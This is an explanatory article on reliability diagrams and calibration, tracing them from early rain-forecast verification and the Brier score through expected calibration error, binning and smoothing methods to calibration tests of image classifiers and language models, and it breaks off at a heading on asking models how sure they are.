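# Reliability diagrams in weather forecasting, AI calibration and forecasts about AI

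## How weather forecasters built the diagram and how to read it

A reliability diagram, also called a calibration curve or calibration plot, is a graph that compares the probabilities a forecaster gave with how often the events happened. The horizontal axis shows the forecast probability, and the vertical axis shows the observed frequency. If it rained on 70% of the days for which a forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain, the point for those days falls on the diagonal. A forecaster whose points all fall on the diagonal is perfectly calibrated. Meteorologists, who call calibration "reliability", developed the diagram to check rain forecasts. Machine-learning researchers now use it to check whether a neural network's confidence matches its accuracy, and forecasting platforms use it to publish their track records.

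The diagram exists because a single probability is almost impossible to refute. A dry day does not prove a 70% forecast of rain wrong, since about three in ten days with that forecast should be dry. Errors show up only across many forecasts. In their research review *Calibration of Probabilities*, Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) imagined a judge who gives a probability of 0.7 to each of 10,000 independent statements, of which only 25 turn out to be true. The judge's probabilities are plainly wrong, though no single statement proves it. Their review therefore defines calibration over the long run, as a match between each probability the judge gives and the proportion of statements given that probability that are true.

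### From graded forecasts to a score

Murphy found in *The Early History of Probability Forecasts* (1998) that some weather forecasters were already quoting odds in the eighteenth century, correcting a belief that the practice began in 1906. In that year W. Ernest Cooke, the Government Astronomer for Western Australia, proposed that every forecast should carry a number for the weight the forecaster put on it. Of his own 1,951 predictions, those with a weight of 5 ("almost certain to be verified") were right 98.5% of the time, those with a 4 ("normal probability") 93.8%, and those with a 3 ("doubtful") 78.7%. These results are nearly a reliability diagram, but they lack a horizontal axis because Cooke's weights were not probabilities. Without a stated probability for "doubtful", we can't tell whether those forecasts were right too often or too seldom.

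Once forecasters gave real probabilities, they needed a way to score them. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters under the existing schemes often found it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to work out the weather. Glenn Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score that gave them no reason to do so. The Brier score takes the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if it rained, 0 if it did not), squares it, and averages the squares over all forecasts. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier's own version added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" and so ran to 2. The figures here use the later form, which is half of his.)

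Why this removes the temptation takes one line of algebra. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is p but announces f. The score to expect is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster cannot control the last part, and the first part reaches its minimum of zero when f equals p. Announcing any probability other than the one the forecaster believes therefore makes the expected score worse.

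Brier illustrated the score with ten actual forecasts, which scored 0.095. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who couldn't tell one day from another could have said 30% every time and scored 0.21. A second table in the paper sorted 85 forecasts into five classes and gave the observed frequency of rain in each. When the forecasters had said 80% or more, it rained half the time. Brier advised them to adjust their scale, which is the idea behind recalibration, or correcting a forecaster's probabilities with a rule fitted to past results.

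Frederick Sanders (1963) showed that the Brier score is the sum of two measures, each of a different ability. One ability is sorting days into groups by how likely rain is, and the other is assigning each group a probability. A forecaster can be good at one and poor at the other. Sanders applied the idea to a large set of forecasts by instructors and students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Even the inexperienced forecasters assigned probabilities well and showed skill, except with events that happened very rarely or nearly always. Averaging the forecasts of two or more people with similar experience gave better results than the best of them achieved alone.

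The US National Weather Service (then the Weather Bureau) began a nationwide programme of rain probabilities in 1965. Murphy and Winkler (1973), in *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology*, recalled some early resistance from both the public and the forecasters, which faded. The programme produced test data on a scale that, according to *Probability forecasting in meteorology* (1984), no other field could match. Lichtenstein and colleagues reproduced curves for April 1967 to March 1968, each based on more than 16,800 forecasts. The average gap between stated probability and observed frequency was only 0.03 for the period immediately after the forecast and 0.05 for the third period ahead. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from American operational and experimental programmes that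 forecasters can state such probabilities reliably.

Earlier results had been worse, and Allan Murphy had two explanations for the improvement. Forecasters had gained years of practice with probabilities. Also, the 1967–68 figures came from their daily work, whereas some of the older ones came from experiments or from events to which forecasters did not normally assign probabilities.

### Building and reading the plot

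The event has to be defined before anyone can count how often it happened. The American rain forecasts referred to at least 0.01 inch of precipitation at a given point, in practice the official rain gauge, but many forecasters had some other definition in mind. In a year of forecasts from Hartford, Connecticut, it was unclear whether the forecasters meant to include traces of rain, so Robert Winkler and Murphy plotted the results both ways. When they counted traces as rain, the six-hour forecasts were very well calibrated and the twelve-hour forecasts were too low. When they didn't, the six-hour forecasts were too high and the twelve-hour forecasts were very well calibrated.

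With the event fixed, the construction is simple. Take 100 days on which a forecaster used only three probabilities:

- 50 days at 20%, with rain on 5 of them
- 30 days at 50%, with rain on 15
- 20 days at 80%, with rain on 14

The observed frequency for each forecast is the number of rainy days with that forecast divided by the total number of days with it. Here the frequencies are 10%, 50% and 70%, so the three points are at (0.2, 0.1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.7). When forecasters use many different probabilities, each point represents a range of them, called a bin, and its horizontal position is the average forecast in that bin. *Common Verification Methods*, a handbook chapter, recommends centring the bins on 10%, 20% and so on when forecasters round to the nearest ten, which leaves half-width bins at the two ends. A small histogram, or a number beside each point, shows how many forecasts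 each bin holds, because a point based on a handful of cases can land far from the diagonal by chance.

Points below the diagonal mean the forecast probabilities were too high, and points above it mean they were too low. The shape of the whole curve also matters, because two different faults can each put points below the line.

One kind of error is giving probabilities that are too high throughout the range. In 1951 eight professional forecasters in Salt Lake City attached probabilities to 1,095 precipitation forecasts, and most of their curve lay below the diagonal. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that the forecasters were naturally hedging, because people forgive a forecast that made them carry an umbrella unnecessarily more readily than one that let them get wet. Lowering all the probabilities corrects this error.

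The other fault is overconfidence. In 4,138 precipitation forecasts from 1962, the high probabilities were too high and the low ones too low. Overconfidence makes the curve flatter than the diagonal, and the two usually cross near the base rate (the share of all days on which it rained, which meteorologists call climatology). Lowering every forecast would make the low ones worse, so this forecaster needs to move every probability toward the base rate instead. An underconfident forecaster has a curve steeper than the diagonal, because they can tell rainy days from dry ones better than their probabilities suggest.

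In many psychological experiments, people first choose between two answers and then state how likely their choice is to be right, so the scale starts at 50%. Points below the diagonal on such a plot mean overconfidence, because the plot leaves out the low probabilities where overconfidence would appear above the diagonal. This complication will matter for tests of AI systems.

The histogram shows how often the forecaster gave definite forecasts, which the curve does not show. Meteorologists call this sharpness. *Common Verification Methods* compares two statistical methods for predicting heavy precipitation at 72 Canadian stations, each tested on the same 50,000 or so cases. The event occurred less than 5% of the time. One method gave probabilities up to nearly 100%, but all those above 20% were too high, and when it gave more than 60%, heavy precipitation followed only about 30% of the time.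 The other was very reliable but never went above 50%. The second method is much closer to the diagonal, but closeness to the diagonal is not enough to make forecasts useful. A forecaster who gave the base rate every day would have a single point exactly on the diagonal, but the forecasts would not help anyone tell which days were more likely to have heavy precipitation.

### Splitting the Brier score

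In 1973 Murphy found a way to keep these virtues apart in numbers. His formula is

Brier score = reliability term − resolution + uncertainty.

Write pₖ for the forecast in group k, oₖ for the observed frequency in that group, wₖ for the group's share of all forecasts, and b for the base rate. Then:

- **Reliability term** = sum of wₖ(pₖ − oₖ)². This is the average squared vertical distance from the points to the diagonal. Despite the name, smaller is better, and zero means perfect calibration.
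- **Resolution** = sum of wₖ(oₖ − b)². This is the average squared distance from the points to a horizontal line at the base rate. It is large when the groups really do differ in how often it rains, and it enters with a minus sign because it improves the score.
- **Uncertainty** = b(1 − b). It depends only on the weather.

In the 100-day example it rained on 34 days, so b is 0.34.

| Forecast | Share of days | Observed frequency | Reliability term | Resolution |
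|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.5 × 0.10² = 0.0050 | 0.5 × 0.24² = 0.0288 |
| 50% | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.3 × 0.16² = 0.0077 |
| 80% | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.2 × 0.10² = 0.0020 | 0.2 × 0.36² = 0.0259 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.34 | 0.0070 | 0.0624 |

Uncertainty is 0.34 × 0.66 = 0.2244, and the Brier score is 0.007 − 0.0624 + 0.2244 = 0.169. Squaring the 100 individual errors and averaging them gives the same number.

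Murphy's original proof was long. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, reached the same terms by comparing three sets of forecasts: those the forecaster issued, the same forecasts after recalibration, and the base rate repeated every day. Recalibrating the example means replacing 20% with 10% and 80% with 70%, which lowers the score from 0.169 to 0.162, and the difference of 0.007 is the reliability term. Forecasting the base rate of 34% every day scores 0.2244, which is the uncertainty term. Subtracting 0.162 from that gives the resolution term, 0.0624. If a bin holds different forecasts, such as 61% and 68%, the formula uses their average, so the three terms may not add up exactly to the score of the forecasts as issued.

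The split also explains why Brier scores can be misleading on their own. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster without skill can score 0.21 by forecasting 30% every day. If thunderstorms occur on 5% of days, forecasting 5% every day scores below 0.05. The second score looks far better only because thunderstorms are rarer. Comparing Brier scores across different sets of events can therefore mislead unless one first accounts for the uncertainty term.

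Resolution is harder to improve than reliability, the other term that depends on the forecaster. Zhu and Ebert, of the American and Australian weather research centres, point out that statistical correction can in principle always fix reliability, while assigning new probabilities to the same groups of forecasts doesn't improve resolution. A forecaster who cannot tell wet days from dry ones needs better information. The samples of American rain forecasts in *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts* fit this pattern, as they were relatively well calibrated and skilful but somewhat lacking in resolution.

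### The attributes diagram

An ordinary reliability diagram shows the distances used to calculate the reliability term but has no line from which to measure resolution. In 1986 Hsu and Murphy added the missing lines and called the result an attributes diagram. Two of the lines, one horizontal and one vertical, mark the base rate and cross on the diagonal at (b, b). Points on the horizontal line have no resolution. Kröner, Rust and colleagues (2015) note in *RelDiag*, the manual for a plotting tool, that the diagram also shows the uncertainty, which equals the area of the rectangle that the two lines cut off in the top left corner. In the example, this rectangle is 0.34 wide and 0.66 high.

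The third line, the no-skill line, runs halfway between the horizontal base-rate line and the diagonal. Skill here means improvement over repeating the base rate every day. Since that strategy scores exactly the uncertainty, the proportional improvement, known as the Brier skill score, comes to

(resolution − reliability term) / uncertainty.

For the example this is 0.0554 / 0.2244, or about 25%. Each group adds to the numerator if its share of the resolution exceeds its share of the reliability term. This happens when (oₖ − b)² is larger than (oₖ − pₖ)², meaning that the observed frequency is closer to the forecast than to the base rate. The break-even point is the midpoint, oₖ = (b + pₖ)/2. These midpoints form the no-skill line, which passes through (b, b) with half the slope of the diagonal. Points to the right of the vertical base-rate line add skill if they are above the no-skill line,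 and points to the left add skill if they are below it.

All three example points pass:

- At a forecast of 80% the no-skill line stands at 0.57. The observed 0.70 lies above it, between the line and the diagonal.
- At 50% the line stands at 0.42, and the observed 0.50 is on the diagonal itself.
- At 20% the line stands at 0.27. The observed 0.10 is below it, and below the diagonal too.

The last case shows that a point can add skill even when it lies on the far side of the diagonal from the no-skill line, although JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, an online guide by an international working group on the subject, mentions only points between the two lines as adding skill. The forecaster said 20% when 10% would have been right, but 20% was still much closer than the base rate of 34%. Weighted by its 50 days, this group adds about 0.024 to the top of the fraction, as much as the 80% group and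 three times as much as the perfectly calibrated 50% group, whose observed frequency was closer to the base rate.

The sharper of the two Canadian methods falls below the no-skill line for forecasts close to 100%. With a base rate of about 5%, the line there is near 0.52, but heavy precipitation followed only about 30% of those forecasts. They therefore made the Brier score worse than always forecasting the base rate would have, even though the method had picked out occasions with at least six times the usual risk. *Common Verification Methods* defends such forecasts because a sharp forecast works as an alert, which can be worth some loss of reliability. But relabelling those forecasts as 30% would still have singled out the high-risk occasions, and it would have moved the point onto the diagonal.

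## What the diagram can and cannot prove

The calculations so far treat the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, but chance shifts every point on the diagram. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives ten events a 70% chance, the probability that between five and nine of them happen is about 92%. A point at 50% or 90% is therefore little evidence of miscalibration. With 1,000 such forecasts, the share usually stays between about 67% and 73%, and a point at 50% would be very strong evidence of miscalibration. The typical deviation is √(p(1 − p)/n) for n forecasts of probability p, so halving it takes four times as many forecasts.

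### Consistency bars

Bröcker and Smith (2007), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, proposed drawing this range on the diagram itself, as a consistency bar for each bin. Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, describe the procedure:

1. From the n forecasts the forecaster issued, draw n at random, putting each one back after drawing it. Some forecasts will appear twice and others not at all.
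2. Invent an outcome for each drawn forecast, using the forecast's own probability. A 70% forecast gets "rain" with a chance of 70%.
3. Sort the results into bins and calculate the observed frequency in each.
4. Repeat many times. Vaicenavicius and colleagues used 1,000 rounds.
5. In each bin, drop the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of the frequencies and draw a bar across the rest.

The second step makes every simulated forecaster perfectly calibrated, so the bars show how far luck alone can move a point.

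The 100-day example above now looks like weaker evidence of miscalibration. The forecaster said 20% on 50 days, and it rained on 5 of them. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would see 5 or fewer rainy days about 5% of the time, so the point is right at the end of its bar. The forecaster said 80% on 20 days, and it rained on 14 of them. Luck alone would produce 14 or fewer about one time in five, so that point is well inside its bar, and it would be premature to tell the forecaster to say 70% instead.

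A point inside its bar doesn't show that the forecaster is calibrated. For ten forecasts of 70%, the bar runs from 50% to 90%, and if the events actually happen 55% of the time, the point will still land inside it about three times in four. When a diagram has many bars, it is normal for a point or two to fall outside them even if the forecaster is calibrated. Tygert (2020), in *Plots of the cumulative differences between observed and expected values*, warns that out of a hundred 95% intervals, about five will miss by chance.

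Some diagrams have confidence bands around the plotted curve instead of consistency bars around the diagonal. The bands give a range for the true frequencies.

### Expected calibration error

Machine-learning researchers often reduce the diagram to one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). In the notation used above to split the Brier score, with bins as the groups,

ECE = sum of wₖ|pₖ − oₖ|.

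Expected calibration error is the average vertical distance from the points to the diagonal, weighted by the share of forecasts at each point. Unlike the reliability term of the Brier score, it does not square the distances. For the 100-day example it is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.07.

Luck pushes some points up and others down, but the ECE counts every gap as positive, so the gaps can't offset each other. Even a perfect forecaster therefore ends up above zero. To see by how much, take a bin with nₖ forecasts. The average gap due to luck is about 0.8 × √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)/nₖ), where 0.8 is the average distance of a standard normal variable from zero. If n forecasts spread evenly over K bins, each bin holds n/K of them, and √(p(1 − p)) averages about 0.39 over the range from 0 to 1. So for a perfect forecaster

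expected ECE ≈ 0.8 × 0.39 × √(K/n) ≈ 0.31 × √(K/n).

With ten bins, this is about 0.12 for 64 forecasts and about 0.01 for 10,000. The expected gaps for the three groups in the 100-day example add up to about 0.06, so most of that forecaster's 0.07 could be luck.

An ECE therefore means little without the number of forecasts. A perfectly calibrated model would typically score about 0.12 on 64 forecasts, whereas a score of 0.05 on 10,000 forecasts is five times what we would expect from chance. Vaicenavicius and colleagues object to ranking models by ECE for this reason. They prefer to estimate, by consistency resampling, how often a perfectly calibrated model would score as badly, and they note that the model with the smaller ECE can fail this test while the other passes.

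Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) measured the bias by simulation in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. They simulated a perfectly calibrated model with confidence levels typical of an image classifier, and drew a million samples of 200 predictions each. With the usual 15 bins, the ECE was systematically large even though the model had no calibration error. This matters when people use the ECE to choose a recalibration method. In a test with ten image classifiers and three methods, choosing by the standard ECE matched the researchers' best estimate of the right choice for only three classifiers, while choosing by a less biased measure matched it for seven.

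The bias arises because the calculation uses the same outcomes twice, first to estimate the frequencies and then to measure how far the forecasts are from them. Similarly, *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011) finds that splitting the Brier score makes recalibration look more promising than it is. *V-ECE* (2026) proposes fitting the correction on one part of the data and measuring how much it helps on another. A poor correction then makes the estimate too low instead of too high.

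### Choosing the bins

Binning can also hide errors. Suppose the bin from 60% to 80% holds 100 forecasts of 62%, of which 72 came true, and 100 forecasts of 78%, of which 68 came true. Each set is off by ten percentage points, but the average forecast and the observed frequency are both 70%, so the bin's point lies on the diagonal. Vaicenavicius and colleagues proved that with fixed bins and unlimited data, the ECE never exceeds the true error and often understates it. The ECE can therefore understate the error of some bad forecasters even when the sample is large, while in small samples it overstates the error of good ones.

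Fewer bins give steadier points but a coarser curve. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the sample size, and that bins holding equal numbers of forecasts give less bias than bins of equal width. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) derives bounds on the bias that indicate which number of bins minimises it.

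The number of bins can greatly change a reliability diagram. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted one set of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins. The three diagrams look drastically different, and the 10-bin diagram has a sharp upward spike near 25%. Anyone who chooses the number of bins after seeing the results can therefore influence how reliable the forecasts appear.

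**Merging groups.** Their remedy, CORP, lets the data determine the bins. It assumes that the true frequency never falls as the forecast rises. Where the observed frequencies do fall, CORP treats the drop as noise and merges the neighbouring groups, repeating this until no drop remains. Take 60 forecasts in four groups:

| Forecast | Cases | Events | Observed frequency | After first merger | After second merger |
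|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 2 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 40% | 10 | 5 | 50% | 50% | 47.5% |
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 46.7% | 47.5% |
| 80% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 46.7% | 47.5% |

CORP assumes that events never become less frequent as the forecast probability rises. Between the last two groups the frequency falls from 60% to 40%, so CORP merges them, which gives 14 events in 30 cases, or 46.7%. That is below the 50% in the preceding group, so CORP merges that group too, which gives 19 events in 40 cases, or 47.5%. The finished curve is therefore flat for forecasts from 40% to 80%, which means that in these data the forecaster gained nothing by distinguishing between 40%, 60% and 80%. Replacing the forecasts with the merged frequencies lowers the Brier score from 0.250 to 0.196, the lowest score possible under CORP's assumption.

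Real forecasts also produce such flat stretches. When the European weather centre's system forecast any chance of rain between 40% and 81% for Niamey, it rained there about 48% of the time.

CORP removes the arbitrary choice of bins, but chance still affects the result. Because it picks the frequencies that best fit the outcomes, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will usually seem to gain from the correction. CORP also assumes that an event doesn't become less frequent as its forecast probability rises. This is reasonable for most forecasters, but if a system really did worse when it was more confident, CORP would hide this by merging those forecasts. The bands that Dimitriadis and colleagues draw around the diagonal also assume that the cases are independent, or at least interchangeable.

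**Smoothing.** Błasiok and Nakkiran (2023), in *Smooth ECE*, do without bins. To estimate the frequency at a forecast f, they average all the outcomes and give more weight to forecasts close to f:

estimated frequency at f = sum of K(f, fᵢ)yᵢ / sum of K(f, fᵢ).

Here fᵢ is the i-th forecast, yᵢ is its outcome (1 or 0), and K is a bell-shaped weight. The width of the bell, or bandwidth, sets the amount of smoothing. At a bandwidth of 0.05, a forecast of 75% gets about 61% as much weight in the estimate for 70% as a forecast of exactly 70% does, and a forecast of 80% gets about 14% as much. The part of the bell that extends past 0 or 1 folds back into the range, which avoids a distortion at the ends.

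Smoothing helps with small samples, but it also helps with large ones, because the ECE can depend on where the bin boundaries fall. If a forecaster says 50.1% before every event and 49.9% before every non-event, with equal numbers of each, a bin boundary at 50% gives an ECE of about 0.5, while a single bin containing both values gives zero. Collecting more data would not show which figure is right. Smoothing treats nearly equal forecasts nearly alike, so tiny changes in the forecasts change the measured error only slightly.

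Błasiok and Nakkiran choose the bandwidth at which the error equals the bandwidth. There is exactly one, because more smoothing never raises their measure of error. They proved that the error at this bandwidth is at least half the distance to the nearest perfectly calibrated forecasts and at most twice the square root of that distance. The forecaster in the example is 0.001 away from saying 50% every time, so the smoothed error cannot exceed about 0.06.

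Smoothing assumes that cases are independent but not that observed frequencies rise with the forecast probability, so it can show a reversal that CORP would flatten. It can also blur a real jump. In practice, the bandwidth is sometimes still an arbitrary choice. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a study of language models, fixes it at 0.05. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) criticizes smoothed diagrams for leaving out sharpness, which makes some recalibration methods hard to compare.

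Tygert avoids bins and bandwidths by sorting the forecasts from lowest to highest and plotting the running total of outcomes minus forecasts. The slope over any stretch shows the miscalibration there. Chance alone can produce a slope over a short stretch, so only long, steep slopes are good evidence of miscalibration.

### What more data does not fix

The base-rate forecaster will stay on the diagonal however much data we collect, even though those forecasts are useless. Vaicenavicius and colleagues proved more generally that if a forecaster groups cases by any feature and forecasts the true frequency within each group, the forecasts are calibrated. For example, one forecaster might look only at the month and another only at the wind direction. They would disagree about most days, but a million days of data would put both on the diagonal, so calibration alone can't show which one to follow.

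Errors in subgroups can also cancel out. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on 100 days at the coast and 100 days inland, and it rains on 40 of the coastal days and 20 of the inland days. The pooled result is 60 days out of 200, or 30%, so the point lies on the diagonal, and more data would only make its position there more certain. Vaicenavicius and colleagues describe a classifier that divides its probability among three classes. When it gives the first class 10%, the true rate is either 20% or zero, depending on how it splits the rest between the other two. The two cases are equally common, so the curve for the first class looks perfect.

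The obvious remedy is to plot a separate curve for each subgroup, but each curve then has fewer cases and longer bars, and somebody has to think of the right subgroups first. *Cumulative deviation of a subpopulation from the full population* (Tygert, 2021) extends the running-total plot to this problem by comparing a subgroup's outcomes with those of everyone with similar scores. Real examples of cancelling errors in AI systems and people's forecasts appear below.

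Correlated outcomes cause a different problem, because they carry less information than the same number of independent outcomes. Pinson, McSharry and Madsen (2010), in *Reliability diagrams for non-parametric density forecasts of continuous variables*, studied forecasts of wind power, where one windy hour tends to follow another. Their simulations showed that this correlation moves the points further from the diagonal than ordinary consistency bars allow for, so a reliable forecaster can look unreliable. They built a resampling method that takes the correlation into account. For yes-or-no events, they thought independence might be an acceptable assumption, since the forecasts in any one bin may be spread across the whole period.

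That defence fails when many forecasts depend on one cause, such as a single storm or election. If every pair of outcomes has correlation ρ, then n forecasts of the same probability are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 forecasts are worth about 9, and 10,000 are worth just under 10. Collecting more forecasts about the same storm is then almost pointless, and only new storms help.

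### Seidenfeld's argument

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld (1985), in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules*, argued against rewarding forecasters for calibration alone. He objected to calibration surveys that ignore the connections between their questions, which is the problem of correlated outcomes again. He also had two objections to calibration as a goal. In the long run, he argued, it gives no reason to prefer one forecaster to another, because anyone who has coherent probabilities and learns the outcomes along the way is almost certain that they will end up calibrated. In the short run, a calibration score gives forecasters an incentive to hedge.

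A forecaster can improve their expected reliability term, where lower is better, by ignoring what they know. Suppose they know that the chance of rain is 10% on 50 days and 90% on another 50, with each day independent. Honest forecasts produce two points based on 50 days each, and luck alone gives them an expected reliability term of 0.0018. Saying 50% every day produces one point based on 100 days and halves the expected term to 0.0009, even though it discards everything the forecaster knows about individual days. A forecaster could also use past results to choose a misleading forecast. If it has rained on seven of the nine days given a 70% forecast, forecasting 70% on a day that is certain to be dry brings the observed frequency to exactly 70%.

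The standard reply is to use a score like Brier's, which is "proper" (it rewards honest forecasts) and counts resolution as well as calibration. The honest forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.09 and the hedger 0.25, where lower is better. Hedging improves reliability by 0.0009 but loses about 0.16 in resolution. *Theory and tools of statistical forecast verification* (Buschow and Bröcker, 2023) explains that every strictly proper score splits into the same three parts (reliability, resolution and uncertainty), so the reply doesn't depend on Brier's formula.

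Rewarding forecasters with a proper score answers the worry about hedging, but it accepts Seidenfeld's conclusion that calibration alone is the wrong thing to reward. It also leaves open which proper score to use, and different scores can rank the same forecasters differently. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compared forecasts of solar flares. The Korean Space Weather Agency beat Trinity College Dublin on the Brier score, 0.184 to 0.193. On the logarithmic score, where the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, Trinity scored 0.587 and the Korean agency scored infinity, because it had given a probability of zero to an outcome that occurred.

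## Controlled tests of neural networks, language models and forecasting bots

Researchers can test an AI system on thousands of unrelated questions whose answers they already know. This avoids many of the problems that small samples and correlated outcomes cause in weather records.

Reliability diagrams reached machine learning through statistics. For the diagram, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) cites a 1983 article on comparing forecasters by the statisticians Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg, and a 2005 paper by Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana. The 2005 paper showed that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on yes-or-no tasks, but Guo and colleagues found that newer networks did not.

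### Confidence against accuracy

A rain forecast gives the probability of one event, but an image classifier gives a probability for each of many classes. Reliability diagrams in machine learning usually use only the highest probability, which is the model's confidence in the answer it chose. The horizontal axis shows this confidence, and the vertical axis shows accuracy, the share of those answers that were right. Points below the diagonal therefore mean overconfidence, as in the psychological experiments described earlier. With k classes, the highest probability can't be less than 1/k, so no points appear below that value on the horizontal axis.

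This plot doesn't check the probabilities given to the other classes. Suppose a model gives "cat" 60%, "dog" 30% and "fox" 10% on each of 1,000 photographs, of which 600 show cats and 400 show foxes. The point lies on the diagonal, although the probabilities for dogs and foxes are badly wrong. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call calibration of the top class alone weaker but more practical than calibration over all classes.

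### Why newer networks were overconfident

Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer network designed in the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet. Both classified small photographs from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was far higher than its accuracy, while LeNet's was close to its accuracy. With 15 bins and 10,000 test images, the expected calibration error was 4.85% for LeNet and 16.53% for ResNet. At that sample size, a perfectly calibrated network would show an error of only about 1% by chance.

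To look for causes, Guo and colleagues varied the design of the networks. Calibration was worse in deeper and wider networks, in networks with batch normalisation (which rescales the signals between layers), and in networks with less weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They don't claim to have shown causation, but they suggest a mechanism. Training minimises the logarithmic score on the training images. Once a large network classifies nearly all of those correctly, it can still improve the score by becoming more confident, and on new images the extra confidence isn't justified. Late in training, one ResNet became more accurate but less well calibrated. On test images, its share of wrong answers fell from 29% to 27% while its logarithmic score got worse.

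### Temperature scaling

Their remedy uses a single number. A classifier first computes a raw score, or logit, for each class and then converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit z by a temperature T before the conversion:

probability of class k = exp(zₖ/T) / sum of exp(zⱼ/T).

If three classes have logits of 3, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 84%, 11% and 4% at T = 1, and 63%, 23% and 14% at T = 2. The order of the classes stays the same, so the model picks the same answers and its accuracy does not change. To choose T, researchers set aside some labelled images (5,000 for CIFAR-100) and use the value that gives the best logarithmic score on them.

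| Data | Network | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs | ResNet, 110 layers | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | LeNet, 5 layers | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| ImageNet photographs | ResNet, 152 layers | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| 20 News articles | Deep averaging network | 8.02% | 4.11% |
| Reuters articles | Deep averaging network | 0.85% | 0.91% |

The corrected ResNet's error of 1.26% is about what a perfectly calibrated network would score by chance. More flexible corrections did worse. Isotonic regression, which merges groups in the same way as CORP, left an error of 4.99%. Matrix scaling, which has about 10,000 adjustable numbers for 100 classes, overfitted the 5,000 images and raised the error to 25.49%. The success of a correction with only one adjustable number suggests that the ResNet was overconfident in much the same way throughout its range.

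Temperature scaling is still used. Ray and Srivastava (2026), in *VOLTA*, made it the last step of an image classifier. The classifier had an error of 0.010 on the ten-class CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 0.044 to 0.102 for the other methods they tested.

Minderer and colleagues tested 180 image models from 16 families and found that more accurate networks were not generally worse calibrated, contrary to what the 2017 results suggested. Two newer designs without the usual convolutional layers, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, were highly accurate and among the best calibrated, even after temperature scaling had removed every model's overall over- or underconfidence. Within most families, the larger models were slightly worse calibrated but made fewer mistakes. Using 300 times as many images for the initial training made no consistent difference to calibration. Minderer and colleagues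 suspect that architecture matters most for calibration.

They also tested the models on images with added blur, noise and similar damage. Calibration generally got worse as the damage increased, though more slowly for the two newer designs. On these images, larger models were better calibrated. Guo and colleagues assume that the images used to choose T come from the same source as those the network is later used on, so a correction fitted to clean images is not guaranteed to work on damaged ones.

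### Language models before and after post-training

A language model also produces a probability for each possible next word or word fragment (token). On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read off the probabilities of the letters A to D. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) includes two reliability diagrams of these probabilities, based on part of MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. The diagrams include all four options for each question, so they cover low probabilities as well as high ones. Exactly one option in four is correct, so forecasts that are too high must be balanced by others that are too low. Overconfidence then appears as a curve that is too flat, as it does for rain forecasters.

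GPT-4 was highly calibrated after pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. It became significantly worse calibrated during post-training, in which OpenAI taught it to follow instructions and give answers that people preferred. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* offers an explanation. Pre-training and training on example answers both use a proper score, which rewards honest probabilities, but training on people's preferences between answers does not. The paper tested this explanation on three versions of one small model, Mistral-7B. As predicted, the version with preference training was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

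Calibration also differed greatly between model generations. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on practice material for the US medical licensing exam. Answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time, but those to which GPT-3.5 gave a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

Developers rarely publish calibration results for newer models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, found none in the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They present this as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. Outsiders often cannot use token probabilities to measure calibration themselves, either. According to Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for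 LLM-as-a-Judge*, these have never been available for Claude models and stopped being available for Gemini models with 3.1 Pro.

### Asking a model how sure it is

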